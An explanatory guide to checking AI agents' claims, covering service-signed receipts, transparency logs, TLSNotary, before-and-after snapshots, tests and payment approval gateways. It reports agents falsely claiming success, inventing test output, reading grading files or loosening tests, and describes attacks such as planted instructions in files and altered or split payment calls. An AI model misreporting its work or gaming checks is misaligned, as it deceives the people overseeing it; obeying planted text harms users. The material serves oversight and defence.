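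DKIM may be more useful for email that services send to the user. An order confirmation normally carries the signature of the shop or its mailing company. An agent that manages the mailbox could delete the confirmation but couldn't forge one with a valid signature. For most users today, this is the closest thing to a receipt signed by the service. The user should check the order number and date as well as the signature, because an old confirmation also has a valid signature. She should check the signature soon, since it becomes hard to verify once the domain's owner withdraws the public key.

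*DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) describes a planned successor to DKIM based on "signing the source and destination of every email". It would show which address the server sent the message to. The specification, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2026), is still a draft, last updated on 1 November 2026.

### A receipt for every call

Figuera's protocol, Sello, would have every service sign a receipt for each request it gets from an agent. It requires some preparation. The agent's owner, here the user, creates a key pair for encryption. Each service has its own signing key, which a public registry lists. The agent carries an authorization token, a signed permit that it shows to each service. The token contains the owner's public key and can name the logs to use. For the email to Dana, Sello would work like this:

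1. The agent asks the mail service to send the contract and presents its token.
2. The service checks the token's signature, then sends the email or refuses.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result ("success", "error" or "denied") and hashes of the request and the response.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key and signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
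5. It submits the receipt to a public log, which returns a proof that the receipt is in the log.
6. The owner's software computes the hash of the token and asks the log for every receipt marked with that hash.
7. For each receipt, the software checks the log's proof and the service's signature, then decrypts the contents. The owner can now compare them with the agent's report.

The agent and the operator never hold a service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. They also can't have a receipt encrypted for someone else, because changing the owner's key in the token would invalidate the token's signature. The owner also learns about requests that a service refused.

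### The tree behind a public log

With a Merkle tree, the proof that a log contains a receipt is much shorter than the full list of receipts. The log's software hashes each receipt, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. This toy version has four receipts, A to D, and combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 5, adding the right one, and taking the remainder after dividing by 97.

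| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash each receipt | | A = 12, B = 30, C = 41, D = 8 |
| Combine A and B | 12 × 5 + 30 = 90 | 90 |
| Combine C and D | 41 × 5 + 8 = 213 | 19 |
| Combine both results into the root | 90 × 5 + 19 = 469 | 81 |

To prove that C is in the log, the log sends the owner two numbers, 8 (the hash of D) and 90 (A and B combined). The owner's software hashes C itself, gets 41 and repeats the last two calculations. If the result is 81, C is in the tree. If someone had altered C so that its hash became 42, the result would be 86.

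Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A log of eight receipts needs three hashes, and a log of 1,048,576 receipts (2 to the 20th power) needs 20. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof for the larger log is 640 bytes, while its receipts would fill about 490 megabytes.

Real logs also hash receipts differently from pairs of hashes. Under the Certificate Transparency standard, which Vega's *Transparency log* summarizes, a program puts the byte 0 in front of an entry before hashing it, and the byte 1 in front of a pair of hashes. This stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

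The proof is only as reliable as the root. A dishonest log operator could show the owner one root and everyone else another, creating the kind of fork described earlier. Sello therefore requires independent witnesses to sign each root as well.

A receipt can still be false. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who works on transparency logs, says they let an operator stake its reputation to give other people time to verify the entries. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people easily forget some of the checks, because a log that passes a few of them already seems verified. The agent's owner still has to compare the receipts with the agent's report.

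### What a receipt costs

On an Apple laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. At the speed measured for batches, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Not counting the log's proof, a receipt is 467 bytes however long the email is, because it contains only hashes of the request and response.

Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times leave out network delay, which would probably be much longer. Sello's reference log is Rekor, a public log run by the open-source project Sigstore. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version takes a few seconds to respond because it processes requests in batches. The service can submit the receipt in the background so the agent doesn't have to wait. But if the service crashes before submitting the receipt, the receipt could be lost, much like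 the decisions in Shaw's database test, unless the service has saved a copy to disk.

### What valid receipts can leave out

Suppose an agent made 20 calls, one of which sent an email to the wrong person, and the log returns only 10 receipts. All 10 can pass every check even if the receipt for that email is missing, because an inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, not that the log returned every matching receipt.

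The owner could download the entire log and search it herself, or services could publish each receipt in several logs, so that hiding a receipt would require all the log operators to cooperate. A log operator could also sign a statement that a search result includes every matching receipt. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index* describes one way to support such a statement, using an index like the one at the back of a book. Users can verify both the search results and how the index was built.

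Rekor doesn't yet offer such an index, though Sigstore plans one. For now, Rekor is a poor fit for Sello. Version 1, which Sigstore is keeping as the default "for the foreseeable future", may not support searches by the token's hash. Version 2 has no search index, no longer accepts the receipt format that Sello uses, and doesn't return the signed timestamps that Sello needs to deal with stolen keys.

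A thief who has a service's signing key can forge receipts with any date. To limit the damage, Sello goes by when a receipt was added to the log. If a thief steals the bank's key on Monday and the bank revokes it on Wednesday, a forgery logged on Friday fails even if it is dated the week before, but one logged on Tuesday still passes. Owners may use a copy of the revocation list that is up to a day old, so they could accept forgeries for a little longer. They also have to trust the registry's publisher, since a false entry could link a forger's key to the bank's name.

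A shop that colludes with the operator could sign a receipt for an order that the agent never placed, or issue a second receipt for a real order. The owner's software ignores a repeated receipt if the contents match and the times fall within the same second, but the shop could change the time. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from different services. For example, a real purchase should produce one receipt from the shop and another from the payment company. The comparison helps only if both issue receipts and at least one is honest.

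An agent can also act through a service that doesn't issue receipts. The owner then finds an empty log and can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere. She would also miss anything the agent did with a different token or an ordinary password, because she searches by the hash of the token she knows about. Figuera proposes, but hasn't built, a feature in which selected services issue "heartbeat" receipts at regular intervals, even when the agent is idle, so that a gap would suggest someone is blocking receipts. But the operator could block the heartbeats too, and heartbeats wouldn't reveal an action at a service outside the scheme.

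Even a genuine receipt may not be enough to verify the claim. The receipt for Dana's email would show that a request to the mail service succeeded at a certain time, but it would contain only a hash of the whole request, from which the owner couldn't read the recipient or the contract. To check them, she would need the exact request, which she would probably have to get from the operator's log. If the hash of the logged request matches the one in the receipt, the log entry is what the mail service received. If the operator withholds the log, she may be unable to check the recipient or the contract.

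Services can get around this by adding their own fields, which Sello allows. A mail service could include the recipient's address and the attachment's hash, and the owner could compare that hash with the hash of the contract on her disk. Encryption would keep these fields private. But the public part of a receipt still identifies the service and contains the token's hash, so an outsider could count how often the holder of one token used a particular bank.

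### No known users so far

According to Figuera, no service had adopted Sello in 2026, and none is known to have adopted it since. Sello's Python package for services reached version 0.1.13 in June 2026, but its example uses a mock calendar and a log on the developer's own computer.

Services have little reason to issue receipts, as Figuera acknowledges. A law could require them, payment companies could refuse to settle purchases without them, or customers could pay more for services that provide them. The EU's logging rule doesn't require them.

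Figuera compared Sello with seven similar systems and found that in most of them the agent's or operator's side signs the receipt. The closest to Sello is Signet, in which a tool's server can sign its responses with its own key. That signature is independent only if the operator doesn't run the server.

The company AgentLair announced on DEV Community that every agent action now gets a receipt that anyone can verify without the company's help. The receipt comes from a public log and shows that somebody registered a statement such as "agent sent email". To show that the email went out, the statement would also need to come from the mail service.

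### Proving what a website sent

When a service issues no receipts and the user has no login there, the operator might offer a screenshot, which anyone can edit. The operator can fake a recording of the connection to the website too. Websites encrypt their connections with a protocol called TLS, in which the visitor and the server share the same secret key. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) points out that the visitor can use that key to produce a transcript with any content.

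TLSNotary, an open-source program, solves this by adding a witness to the connection. Suppose a vendor's agent paid a customer's invoice from the vendor's bank account, which the customer can't access. The vendor loads the bank's payment page while the customer's computer acts as the witness.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In MPC (multi-party computation) mode, the vendor's and customer's computers jointly perform the vendor's side of the connection. Neither has the whole key, so the vendor can't forge the bank's reply. In proxy mode, the customer's computer relays encrypted traffic that it can't read, and the vendor then proves that the traffic came from a genuine session with the bank. In both modes, the vendor can reveal the amount and hide the account number.

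| | MPC mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who connects to the website | The vendor | The witness |
| Time for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response | 3.6 to 15.5 seconds | 1.0 to 2.0 seconds |
| Main drawback | About 30 MB of data to upload first | An attacker could redirect the witness to a fake website |

The times come from TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), which simulated cable, mobile and fiber connections. On a slow connection of 5 megabits per second, the upload for MPC mode takes about 52 seconds. Proxy mode can fail if the witness's server is in a data center, because many websites block visitors from data center addresses.

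A customer who acts as the witness doesn't need to trust anyone else's word about the session. But the proof convinces only the witness, because a vendor and a witness could invent a session together. A court would have to trust the witness, so in such cases an independent notary can take that role and sign a statement about the session. Requiring statements from several notaries makes collusion harder. The parties have to arrange for a witness before the vendor opens the page, because no one can witness the session afterward.

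The proof shows that the bank's server sent certain text during one session. The bank's data could still be wrong, or the bank could reverse the payment an hour later. The vendor also chooses which page to open and what to reveal, so the proof can't rule out a second payment. The customer should insist that the vendor reveal the payment's status, because the vendor could otherwise show "900 euros" and hide "pending".

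A notary can also witness an agent's calls as they happen. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) used TLSNotary to prove that replies from models and tools were genuine, even if the operator was dishonest. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the first notarized exchange took 2.46 seconds, compared with 1.80 for a direct call. The 32nd took 6.61 seconds, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Across five models, the 32nd exchange took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as a direct call, so the paper's summary figure of "typically under 3×" is too low for long sessions.

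The public notary in those tests accepted at most 4 KB of outgoing data per session, which a long agent conversation would soon exceed. The researchers' own notary allowed 64 KB. The operator could still withhold the proofs of any calls it wanted to hide.

TLSNotary is still in development. Its first beta release came out in November 2026. In May, a roadmap from PSE, the group that develops it, listed support for TLS 1.3 as paused. If it is still paused, TLSNotary can't be used with websites that accept only TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol.

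Some companies may not want to wait for proofs of this kind. The payment service Peer used them to verify payments, but by June 2026 it had switched to secure hardware, which cut the time from about 30 seconds to less than one. As TLSNotary notes, Peer's users now have to trust the chip and the company that vouches for it, including with their private data.

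## Inspecting files and databases with a separate tool

The user can inspect files and databases they control directly, without a receipt or witness. Inspection shows the state of the data after the agent has stopped. It can expose a false report even when the log agrees with it, but the user has to prepare before the agent starts.

### Preparing the check

1. Write down the success condition, meaning what should change and what must stay the same.
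2. Take a snapshot of the data and store it where the agent can't write.
3. Let the agent finish, then remove its access so that nothing changes during the check.
4. Read the end state through a separate account that can read but not write, with a program the agent couldn't alter.
5. Compare the end state with the snapshot and the condition, and then with the report.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes how, without a snapshot, an agent can take credit for something that was true before it started. That paper's verifier also confirms that protected fields still have their old values. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 office tasks, compares everything before and after a run, so it can catch changes to records unrelated to the task.

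The checking program should read the stored data, not just the screen. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriCUA* that a run can look successful while the edits remain unsaved. *OpenComputer* (2026) therefore gives each application a checking program that queries it directly. *Task-State Governance* relies on fresh screenshots, which may not reveal an unsaved edit.

### Twelve renamed files

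Suppose a user has twelve scanned invoices and asks an agent to rename each one by date and supplier. The folder must end up with the same twelve files under new names. Before the agent starts, a program lists every file's name and hash. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, because the program computes the hash from the file's contents.

The agent reports that it renamed twelve files and deleted none. The program makes a second list and looks for each old hash in it. Four of the twelve lines, with shortened hashes, look like this:

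| Name before | Hash | Name after | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| scan-01.pdf | 7be1 | 2026-03-02-Adler.pdf | Renamed |
| scan-02.pdf | c05a | 2026-03-04-Brandt.pdf | Renamed |
| scan-07.pdf | 91d4 | None | Missing |
| scan-08.pdf | e2f6 | 2026-03-11-Fischer.pdf | Renamed |

The other eight files match too, so eleven hashes appear under new names and one is missing. If scan-07 and scan-08 came from the same supplier on the same day, the agent may have given both the same new name, and the second file would have replaced the first. The log would then show twelve successful renames and no deletions.

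A missing hash doesn't always mean a lost file. If the folder still holds twelve files and one has an unfamiliar hash, the agent probably changed that file's contents. The agent could also have moved a file, so the program should search other folders for the missing hash. The snapshot should include copies of the files as well as their hashes, so that the user can restore any file that is gone.

Identical files have identical hashes, so the program should count how many files have each hash. If the folder had held two copies of one invoice, a program that only checked whether each old hash still existed would miss the loss of one copy. Changing a file's permissions also doesn't change its hash. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent made hidden password databases readable by every user of the computer. The databases' contents, and therefore their hashes,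 could have stayed the same.

### A missing database row

The same check works for a database, using rows instead of files. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents ThinkingBox, a test environment for business agents that Microsoft researchers built with several universities. In one run, an employee of a fictional bank who had read-only access to an internal application asked the agent for editing access. The agent's request failed with an error because he already had access to the application, but the agent told him, "I've updated your access accordingly."

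The access table should have had 13 rows after the run, but it had 12 because the new permission was missing. The agent had also failed to create the required support ticket. A read-only query for the employee's access would have shown that the report was false.

In another run, an insurance customer asked for more time to pay 210 dollars. She had already had two payment arrangements in 12 months, the most the company allowed. The agent granted a third and accurately reported it. Comparing the report with the database would not reveal the violation, so the success condition also has to include the company's rules.

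ThinkingBox compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the expected one, then lists the fields that differ. This works because every run starts from a fresh copy that only the agent can change. In a live database, a colleague's edit would also change the hash, so a company would have to compare selected rows and fields. To tell who made each change, the company may also need a recorder that logs changes as they happen.

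An end state doesn't show everything the agent did. If the agent copied a customer list to an outside server, the list would look the same as before. If it opened a private file to everyone for an hour and then restored the permissions, the final data wouldn't show that either.

### What version control shows and misses

Programmers often already have a snapshot. Git, the most widely used version control program, saves versions of a project, called commits, and can show every line that differs between two of them.

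*Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's report about Google's coding tool Antigravity, describes a case in which such checks contradicted the agent's report. The agent reported changes to seven files, two of them new, and displayed output in which every test passed. The user searched the computer for the two new files and found neither. The project's Git history contained no matching commits and no mention of the new file names. When confronted, the agent replied that it had invented the test output. That explanation is no better as evidence than its original report, and the case is one user's account.

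Git misses several kinds of change:

| What the agent does | What Git shows | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a file that Git has instructions to ignore, such as a settings file with passwords | Nothing by default | A list of hashes for the whole folder |
| Deletes a file that nobody had added to Git | No deletion | A snapshot that includes the file |
| Changes a database, a mailbox or another folder | Nothing | Reading that system directly |
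| Commits its own changes | No pending changes, though a comparison with an older commit shows them | A commit identifier noted before the run |
| Replaces earlier commits | A history that looks normal | A copy on a server where the agent can't overwrite history |

Git links its commits in a hash chain, so a user who records the latest commit's identifier before the run can check afterward whether that commit is still part of the history. Git also keeps a local list of recent changes to each branch, which the Antigravity user consulted. However, an agent that can write to the project folder can usually erase that list. The author's name on a commit is weak evidence of who made it, because whoever makes the commit can enter any name.

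### What passing tests establish

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running a test or querying a service as verification, but not an agent's remark that the work "looks correct". It also treats a narrow check as verifying only the property it checks. In the invoice example, a test that every file name starts with a date would pass because all eleven remaining names do, but a test that counts the files would fail.

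The agent shouldn't be able to edit the tests. It could loosen a test until faulty work passes, or unintentionally write tests that repeat its own misunderstanding of the request. The user can keep the tests where the agent can't change them, or restore them from the snapshot before the final run. Some tests should also be hidden from the agent, since Bühler and colleagues found that agents sometimes read the files used to grade them. The user's own program should run the tests, because the agent may invent the test output in its report.

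Testing can also damage the work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to set up a code repository to publish a website. Told to verify its work, the model deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost a component that the task required. It tried to rebuild the repository but failed the task, which it had passed when it wasn't told to verify. The inspection should therefore come after the last test.

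### How often finished-looking work is wrong

ThinkingBox contains 507 tasks at five fictional companies, and each model attempts each task 20 times. Li and colleagues analyzed 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. They then counted how many of the failed runs looked complete:

| Signs of completion | Failed runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ended normally, without asking a question | 67,763 | 84.9% |
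| It also made at least one call that can change data | 64,586 | 80.9% |
| The last tool result also contained no error | 53,697 | 67.2% |

The agents passed the other 41,827 runs. Even if all of those showed the same three signs, at least 56% of the runs that looked complete were failures. Wrong values appeared in 77.6% of failed runs, unwanted extra changes in 43.3% and missing changes in 25.4%. Some failed runs had more than one of these errors.

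These figures don't measure false reports, because an agent can end normally and admit that it couldn't do the task. Also, some of the 12 models were weak. Together, the 12 passed only about a third of their runs, while Claude Opus 5, the best model in the full results, passed 66.5%.

An agent can pass a task once and fail it on the next run, so one good result doesn't justify skipping the next check. Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on 241 of the 507 tasks. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, passed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 68 tasks (13%) every time.

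*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) directly measures false success, which occurs when an agent claims a task is complete but the system's state shows it isn't. One of the study's two benchmarks, AppWorld, simulates personal apps for email, shopping and payments. Its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, and a program checks the apps' data.

The often-quoted figure of 75.8% comes from AppWorld and is the share of failed runs in which the agent recorded "success" (1,425 of 1,879). Advani left out runs with no recorded result and two agent designs that recorded "success" every time they finished. The two remaining designs recorded "success" 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their success reports were false. These agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so current agents may do much better.

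The other benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service and tested newer models. Its agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs and falsely claimed success in 616, which is 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. The share of failures falsely claimed as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% to 48% in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani thinks this may explain the low rate, but one set of tasks isn't enough to establish it.

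A developer also found many false successes in a small experiment with browser agents. The developer ran two models 20 times each on four tasks, then compared the final page with a condition that the agents never saw. The agents falsely reported success in 91 of the 160 runs and never reported a failure. The false reports occurred in 38 of the 40 runs of a counting task but in none of the 40 login runs. When the developer deliberately ended the login session midway, one model admitted the failure in 18 of 20 runs. Kraishan's agents similarly noticed explicit errors more often than wrong values. Nobody else had repeated the browser experiment when the developer published it.

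### Why judges that only read the transcript fail

A second AI model can assess what a database query can't, such as whether a summary is fair, but it needs access to the work as well as the agent's account of it.

Advani asked five language models to judge from the tau2-bench transcripts whether the agent had completed its task. The best judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

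Three of the judges gave higher completion scores to runs that ended with confident phrases like "your refund has been processed" than to runs that ended with an admission of failure. The gap was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale of 0 to 1, whether or not the task had succeeded, so these judges scored agents that falsely claimed success above agents that honestly reported failure.

The closing messages are part of the explanation, but removing them raised the best judge's score only from 58% to 64%. AppWorld transcripts have no closing messages, yet the judges scored no higher than 54% on them, apparently because they took a long series of tool calls as a sign of success.

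A simple program that learned word patterns from earlier tau2-bench runs caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were wrong, so it can help a company choose which runs to inspect but can't replace the inspection.

An agent's reasoning can mislead a judge too. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), an agent with persuasive reasoning succeeded about as often as one without it, but two AI judges overestimated the persuasive agent's success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points.

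### What to show an AI inspector

An inspector that can open files and databases is more reliable. Sun and colleagues' inspector, VeriCUA, first looks at the application, then lists what the task requires and checks each item. It can use the agent's completion message to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. If the evidence is insufficient, VeriCUA gives no verdict.

On desktop tasks, VeriCUA accepted 13.9% of failed runs as successes, compared with 27.9% for a judge that couldn't gather its own evidence. On Android tasks, the rates were 7.7% and 15.4%. VeriCUA gave no verdict in about a fifth of runs, and counting those runs as rejected lowers its rates. Even so, about one in five of the desktop runs it accepted had failed.

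Chen and colleagues found that an inspector looks for harm more effectively if it first writes a checklist without using tools. It scored 75.4 out of 100 at identifying unsafe runs when it wrote the checklist as a separate step, and 53.1 when it wrote the checklist and investigated in one step. They also removed the agent's reasoning from the record, because the reasoning could contain false claims, but kept the list of actions. Without that list, the score fell to 69.7.

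Zhang and colleagues tested what to show a second model that reviews code. The reviewer could run its own checks but couldn't change the work, and the agent then revised the work in response to its findings. The table shows the average gain across seven agent models, in percentage points of tasks solved:

| What the reviewer received | Basis for its checks | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
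| Task and changes | Task and the agent's claims | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Task and changes | Task only | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Task, changes and full transcript | Task and the agent's claims | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Task, changes and full transcript | Task only | 9.5 | 3.9 |

The full transcript helped on Terminal-Bench, but the combination that did best there did worst on SWE-bench Verified. Review added 13% to 25% to the cost on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified. Review improved the work, but these results don't measure how often it would catch a false report.

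A reasonable approach is to give the inspector the request, the success condition, the list of actions and read-only access to the end state, but to withhold the agent's reasoning and final report until the inspector has recorded its findings. It can then compare them with each claim in the report. If the inspector needs to run commands or click through an application, as Chen and colleagues' inspector does, it should work on a copy so it can't alter the evidence.

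### Shared mistakes and planted text

The inspector may make the same mistake as the agent. If an invoice is dated 03/04/2026, both might read that as March 4 when the supplier meant April 3, and the inspector would then approve the wrong file name. Using the same model for both jobs, as Sun and colleagues did in their main tests, probably makes this more likely.

A model from another company may help, but it can have the same weaknesses. Advani's five judges came from four companies, and all of them tended to trust false claims of success more than honest admissions of failure. A written condition that the day comes first in dates would prevent the invoice mistake.

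Planted text is another risk because the inspector reads many of the same files as the agent. An invoice could contain hidden instructions to treat the work as complete, and both models might follow them. VeriCUA rejects findings that cite a check the inspector never ran. This prevents some invented evidence, but it wouldn't stop planted text from distorting how the inspector interprets a real file.

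A program that compares hashes or database fields doesn't interpret the text, so it can't follow instructions planted in it. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes dividing the checks between such a program and a model. When a guest asks for a quiet hotel room, the program checks that the request is in the booking record. The model answers only one narrow question, whether the agent told the guest that the room isn't guaranteed. An inspector that has to read untrusted files should be unable to send messages or make payments, so that planted text can at worst cause a wrong verdict.

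## Approving and confirming payments

Payments need two checks because a user may never recover money sent to the wrong account, whereas they can restore a renamed file from a snapshot. Before the money moves, the user approves one exact payment in a way that the agent can't fake or change. Afterward, the user confirms with the bank that the payment reached the state the agent reports. The user needs both checks because an approved payment may still be a draft at the bank, and a completed one may have gone to an account that nobody approved.

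### What "paid" can mean

Banks and payment companies use slightly different terms, but most payments go through some of these states:

| State | What has happened | Does the supplier have the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | The payer's bank has agreed to the payment and, for a card, usually set the money aside | Not yet |
| Pending | Someone has submitted the payment, but the outcome isn't final | Not yet, and the payment may fail |
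| Settled | The money has moved to the payee's bank or payment company | Yes |
| Reversed | A bank or payment company has canceled the payment or taken the money back | No |
| Refunded | The payee has sent the money back in a separate payment | No, although the original payment did settle |

"Authorized" here refers to the bank's decision. It doesn't show that the user approved anything.

Suppose an agent pays a 900-euro invoice by card on Monday. The payment tool returns "approved", and the agent reports, "I paid the invoice." The payment is only authorized, so the supplier has no money yet. The payment settles on Wednesday, which makes the report true. On Friday the supplier notices that someone else had already paid the invoice, and refunds the 900 euros. The agent's log contains the same "approved" entry on all three days.

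The payment company Primer tells its customers to expect separate notices as a payment becomes pending, authorized and settled. Banks may also exchange several status reports about one payment, according to Mambu Payments' *pacs.002.001.10 XSD schema and business logic*, which treats returned payments as a separate process. A claim about a payment should therefore include a state and a time, as in "by noon on Wednesday, the bank's record showed a settled payment of 900 euros to the supplier's account."

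### Confirming the state without the agent

For a bank payment, the user can do the following:

1. Open the bank's app or website directly, not through a link from the agent, and preferably with a login the agent doesn't have.
2. Find the payment and compare the account number, amount, currency and invoice reference with what the user meant to pay.
3. Read the status, and look again once the payment should have settled.
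4. Search for other payments of the same amount or to the same payee, in case the agent paid twice.

A payment identifier from the agent helps the user look up a payment but proves little, because it could belong to a different one, such as last month's. The user should take the supplier's account number from a contract or an earlier payment rather than from the invoice, because a forged invoice can show the right name with the wrong account, and a payment to that account would still match the invoice.

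A company can automate these steps. Open Banking's *Payment Initiation API Profile* describes a British standard under which the bank gives each payment order an identifier, and the company that submitted the order can use it to check the status. If that company is the agent's operator, its report of the status is no more independent than its log, so the customer's own accounting software should query the bank instead. Primer signs its notices with HMAC, so the agent must not have access to the shared key, which it could use to forge them.

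On a public blockchain, anyone can look up a transaction and check whether it succeeded, how much it moved and which address received the money. The user still has to know that the address belongs to the supplier. A completed transfer normally can't be reversed, so any refund appears as a new transaction.

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes checking the approval in the same place. A program on the blockchain would hold the agent's money and release it only for payments covered by a permission the user has signed, such as permission to buy up to three units of a product at 100 dollars each from a named vendor. The program would then record the payment with a link to the permission. The paper presents a design but no measurements.

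### Tying the approval to one payment

Many agents already ask the user before they pay. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that this protects the user only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself, and only if the approval covers exactly the action that runs. A "yes" in the agent's chat window fails the first condition, for the reasons Zhao gives about clicks in an agent's interface. A one-time code fails the second if it can authorize any payment.

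Their gateway, ASU, runs on a separate computer that the agent can't control. For the 900-euro invoice, it works like this:

1. The agent sends the gateway a payment call with the amount and the supplier's account. It may add an explanation.
2. The gateway puts the call into a fixed form that includes every argument, and computes its hash. It refuses calls with unknown arguments or more than one amount. The agent's explanation isn't part of the fixed form.
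3. The gateway's policy allows the call, refuses it or requires approval. If approval is required, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only an identifier.
4. The user opens the gateway's approval page on a phone. The gateway draws this page from the stored call and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs a value computed from the call's hash, the identifier and a random number. It uses a passkey, a private key that stays on the phone.
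6. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
7. The agent returns with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the call it stored.

Anyone with the user's public key can check the receipt later. This fixes a weakness in Kodathala's earlier gateway, which signed with a shared key. The gateway takes about 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needs approval and about the same to verify the signature, so nearly all the delay comes from the network and the person deciding.

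### A payee that changes after approval

Suppose the supplier's account number ends in 417, and an attacker who controls the agent wants to send the money to an account ending in 582. In a toy version of the hash, the gateway multiplies the amount by 5, adds the last three digits of the account number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder.

| Call | Amount | Account | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
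| The one the user approved | 900 | 417 | 900 × 5 + 417 = 4,917 | 67 |
| The one the agent sends afterward | 900 | 582 | 900 × 5 + 582 = 5,082 | 38 |

The user's signature covers 67, so the gateway refuses the second call and pays nobody. If the agent returns with only the identifier, the gateway pays account 417, because it stored the call to pay that account. The approval is valid for one payment, so the agent can't reuse it.

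If the attacker changes the account before the user approves, the hashes still match. The phone then correctly displays the account ending in 582, and the user has to notice that it is wrong. The gateway can help by displaying a warning that the user has never paid this account before.

### Testing the gateway

Kodathala and colleagues simulated attacks on the gateway and on an approval that covered a whole session instead of one action. Attackers who changed an action after approval or reused an old approval always succeeded against the session-wide approval and never against the gateway.

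The success of an attack before approval depends on what the approver reads. In one test, the agent described the action the user wanted while requesting a different one. The attack succeeded in 54% of 609 cases when the approver saw only the agent's description, and in 3% when the gateway produced the approval screen and the approver compared it with the task. But when a simulated approver believed the agent's explanation, the attack still succeeded 54% of the time with the gateway's screen. Removing the explanation lowered this to 5%.

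Some companies use language models as approvers, so the researchers also tested 15 models in that role. In one case, the agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss and secretly added a second recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the gateway's screen. Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% of requests when they read the description and 98% when they saw the screen.

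The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the gateway's screen, but none when shown the description. Most of these refusals happened because the test used placeholder text in the messages. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

An attacker can also split one large payment into several that are too small to require approval. This worked every time until the researchers added a limit on the total. By default, the gateway requires approval again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes. Sending many approval requests in the hope that the user accepts one worked 45% to 60% of the time, even with limits on the number of requests.

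The human approvers in these tests were simulated with assumed error rates, so the results can't show how often real people would notice an attack. The phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted screen on the agent's own computer, but none of the tests involved an attacker who controlled that screen. A separate device should matter more when malware may have infected the computer.

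### What existing agent software does

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten runtimes, the software packages that developers use to build agents. They could test whether a call can change after approval in eight approval mechanisms:

| Approval mechanism | Can the call change after approval? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No, it rejects a resumed run with different arguments |
| AutoGen's code approval | No, it runs exactly the approved code |
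| Model Context Protocol (MCP) Python SDK | No, the server keeps the arguments |
| Google ADK | Only if someone can write to its session database |
| LangGraph | Yes, when someone resumes the run |
| Agno | Yes, when someone resumes the run |
| Pydantic AI | Yes, through the message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI's approval hook | Yes, through another piece of code that runs after it |

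An approval recorded by one of the last four doesn't prove that the user approved the payment the agent made. An earlier study had reported the problem in Agno up to version 3.0.9, and it was still present in 3.1.3, the latest version the researchers tested.

An approval mechanism can keep the call from changing and still mislead the approver. With the MCP package, the server writes the approval message. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both payments went through after the user accepted.

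The researchers could test seven mechanisms for a limit on the number of approval requests, and none had one. Five runtimes let the agent make 20 requests at once. Based on their documentation and code, none of the ten produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify. Developers can add these protections themselves. The researchers also wrote manual test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but didn't run them, so the results don't cover those three tools.

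### The Bybit theft

Even with ASU, the user relies on the gateway's page to see what they are approving, because the phone signs a hash without displaying the payment it represents. Whoever controls the gateway could make the page show one payment and have the phone sign another. Kodathala and colleagues state that their design assumes the page shows the correct payment, so it protects against attacks by the agent but not by the gateway's controller.

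In February 2025, a mismatch between the transaction displayed and the transaction signed cost the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit about 1.5 billion dollars. Moving money out of the exchange's wallet required signatures from several people, who used a web page provided by the wallet company Safe. The page showed them a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave attackers control of the wallet, which they then emptied. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

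Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft for Bybit, found that the attackers had altered the code of Safe's page. The altered code affected only transactions from specific wallets, and the attackers removed it within minutes of the theft. Safe said the attackers had gained access through a developer's compromised computer.

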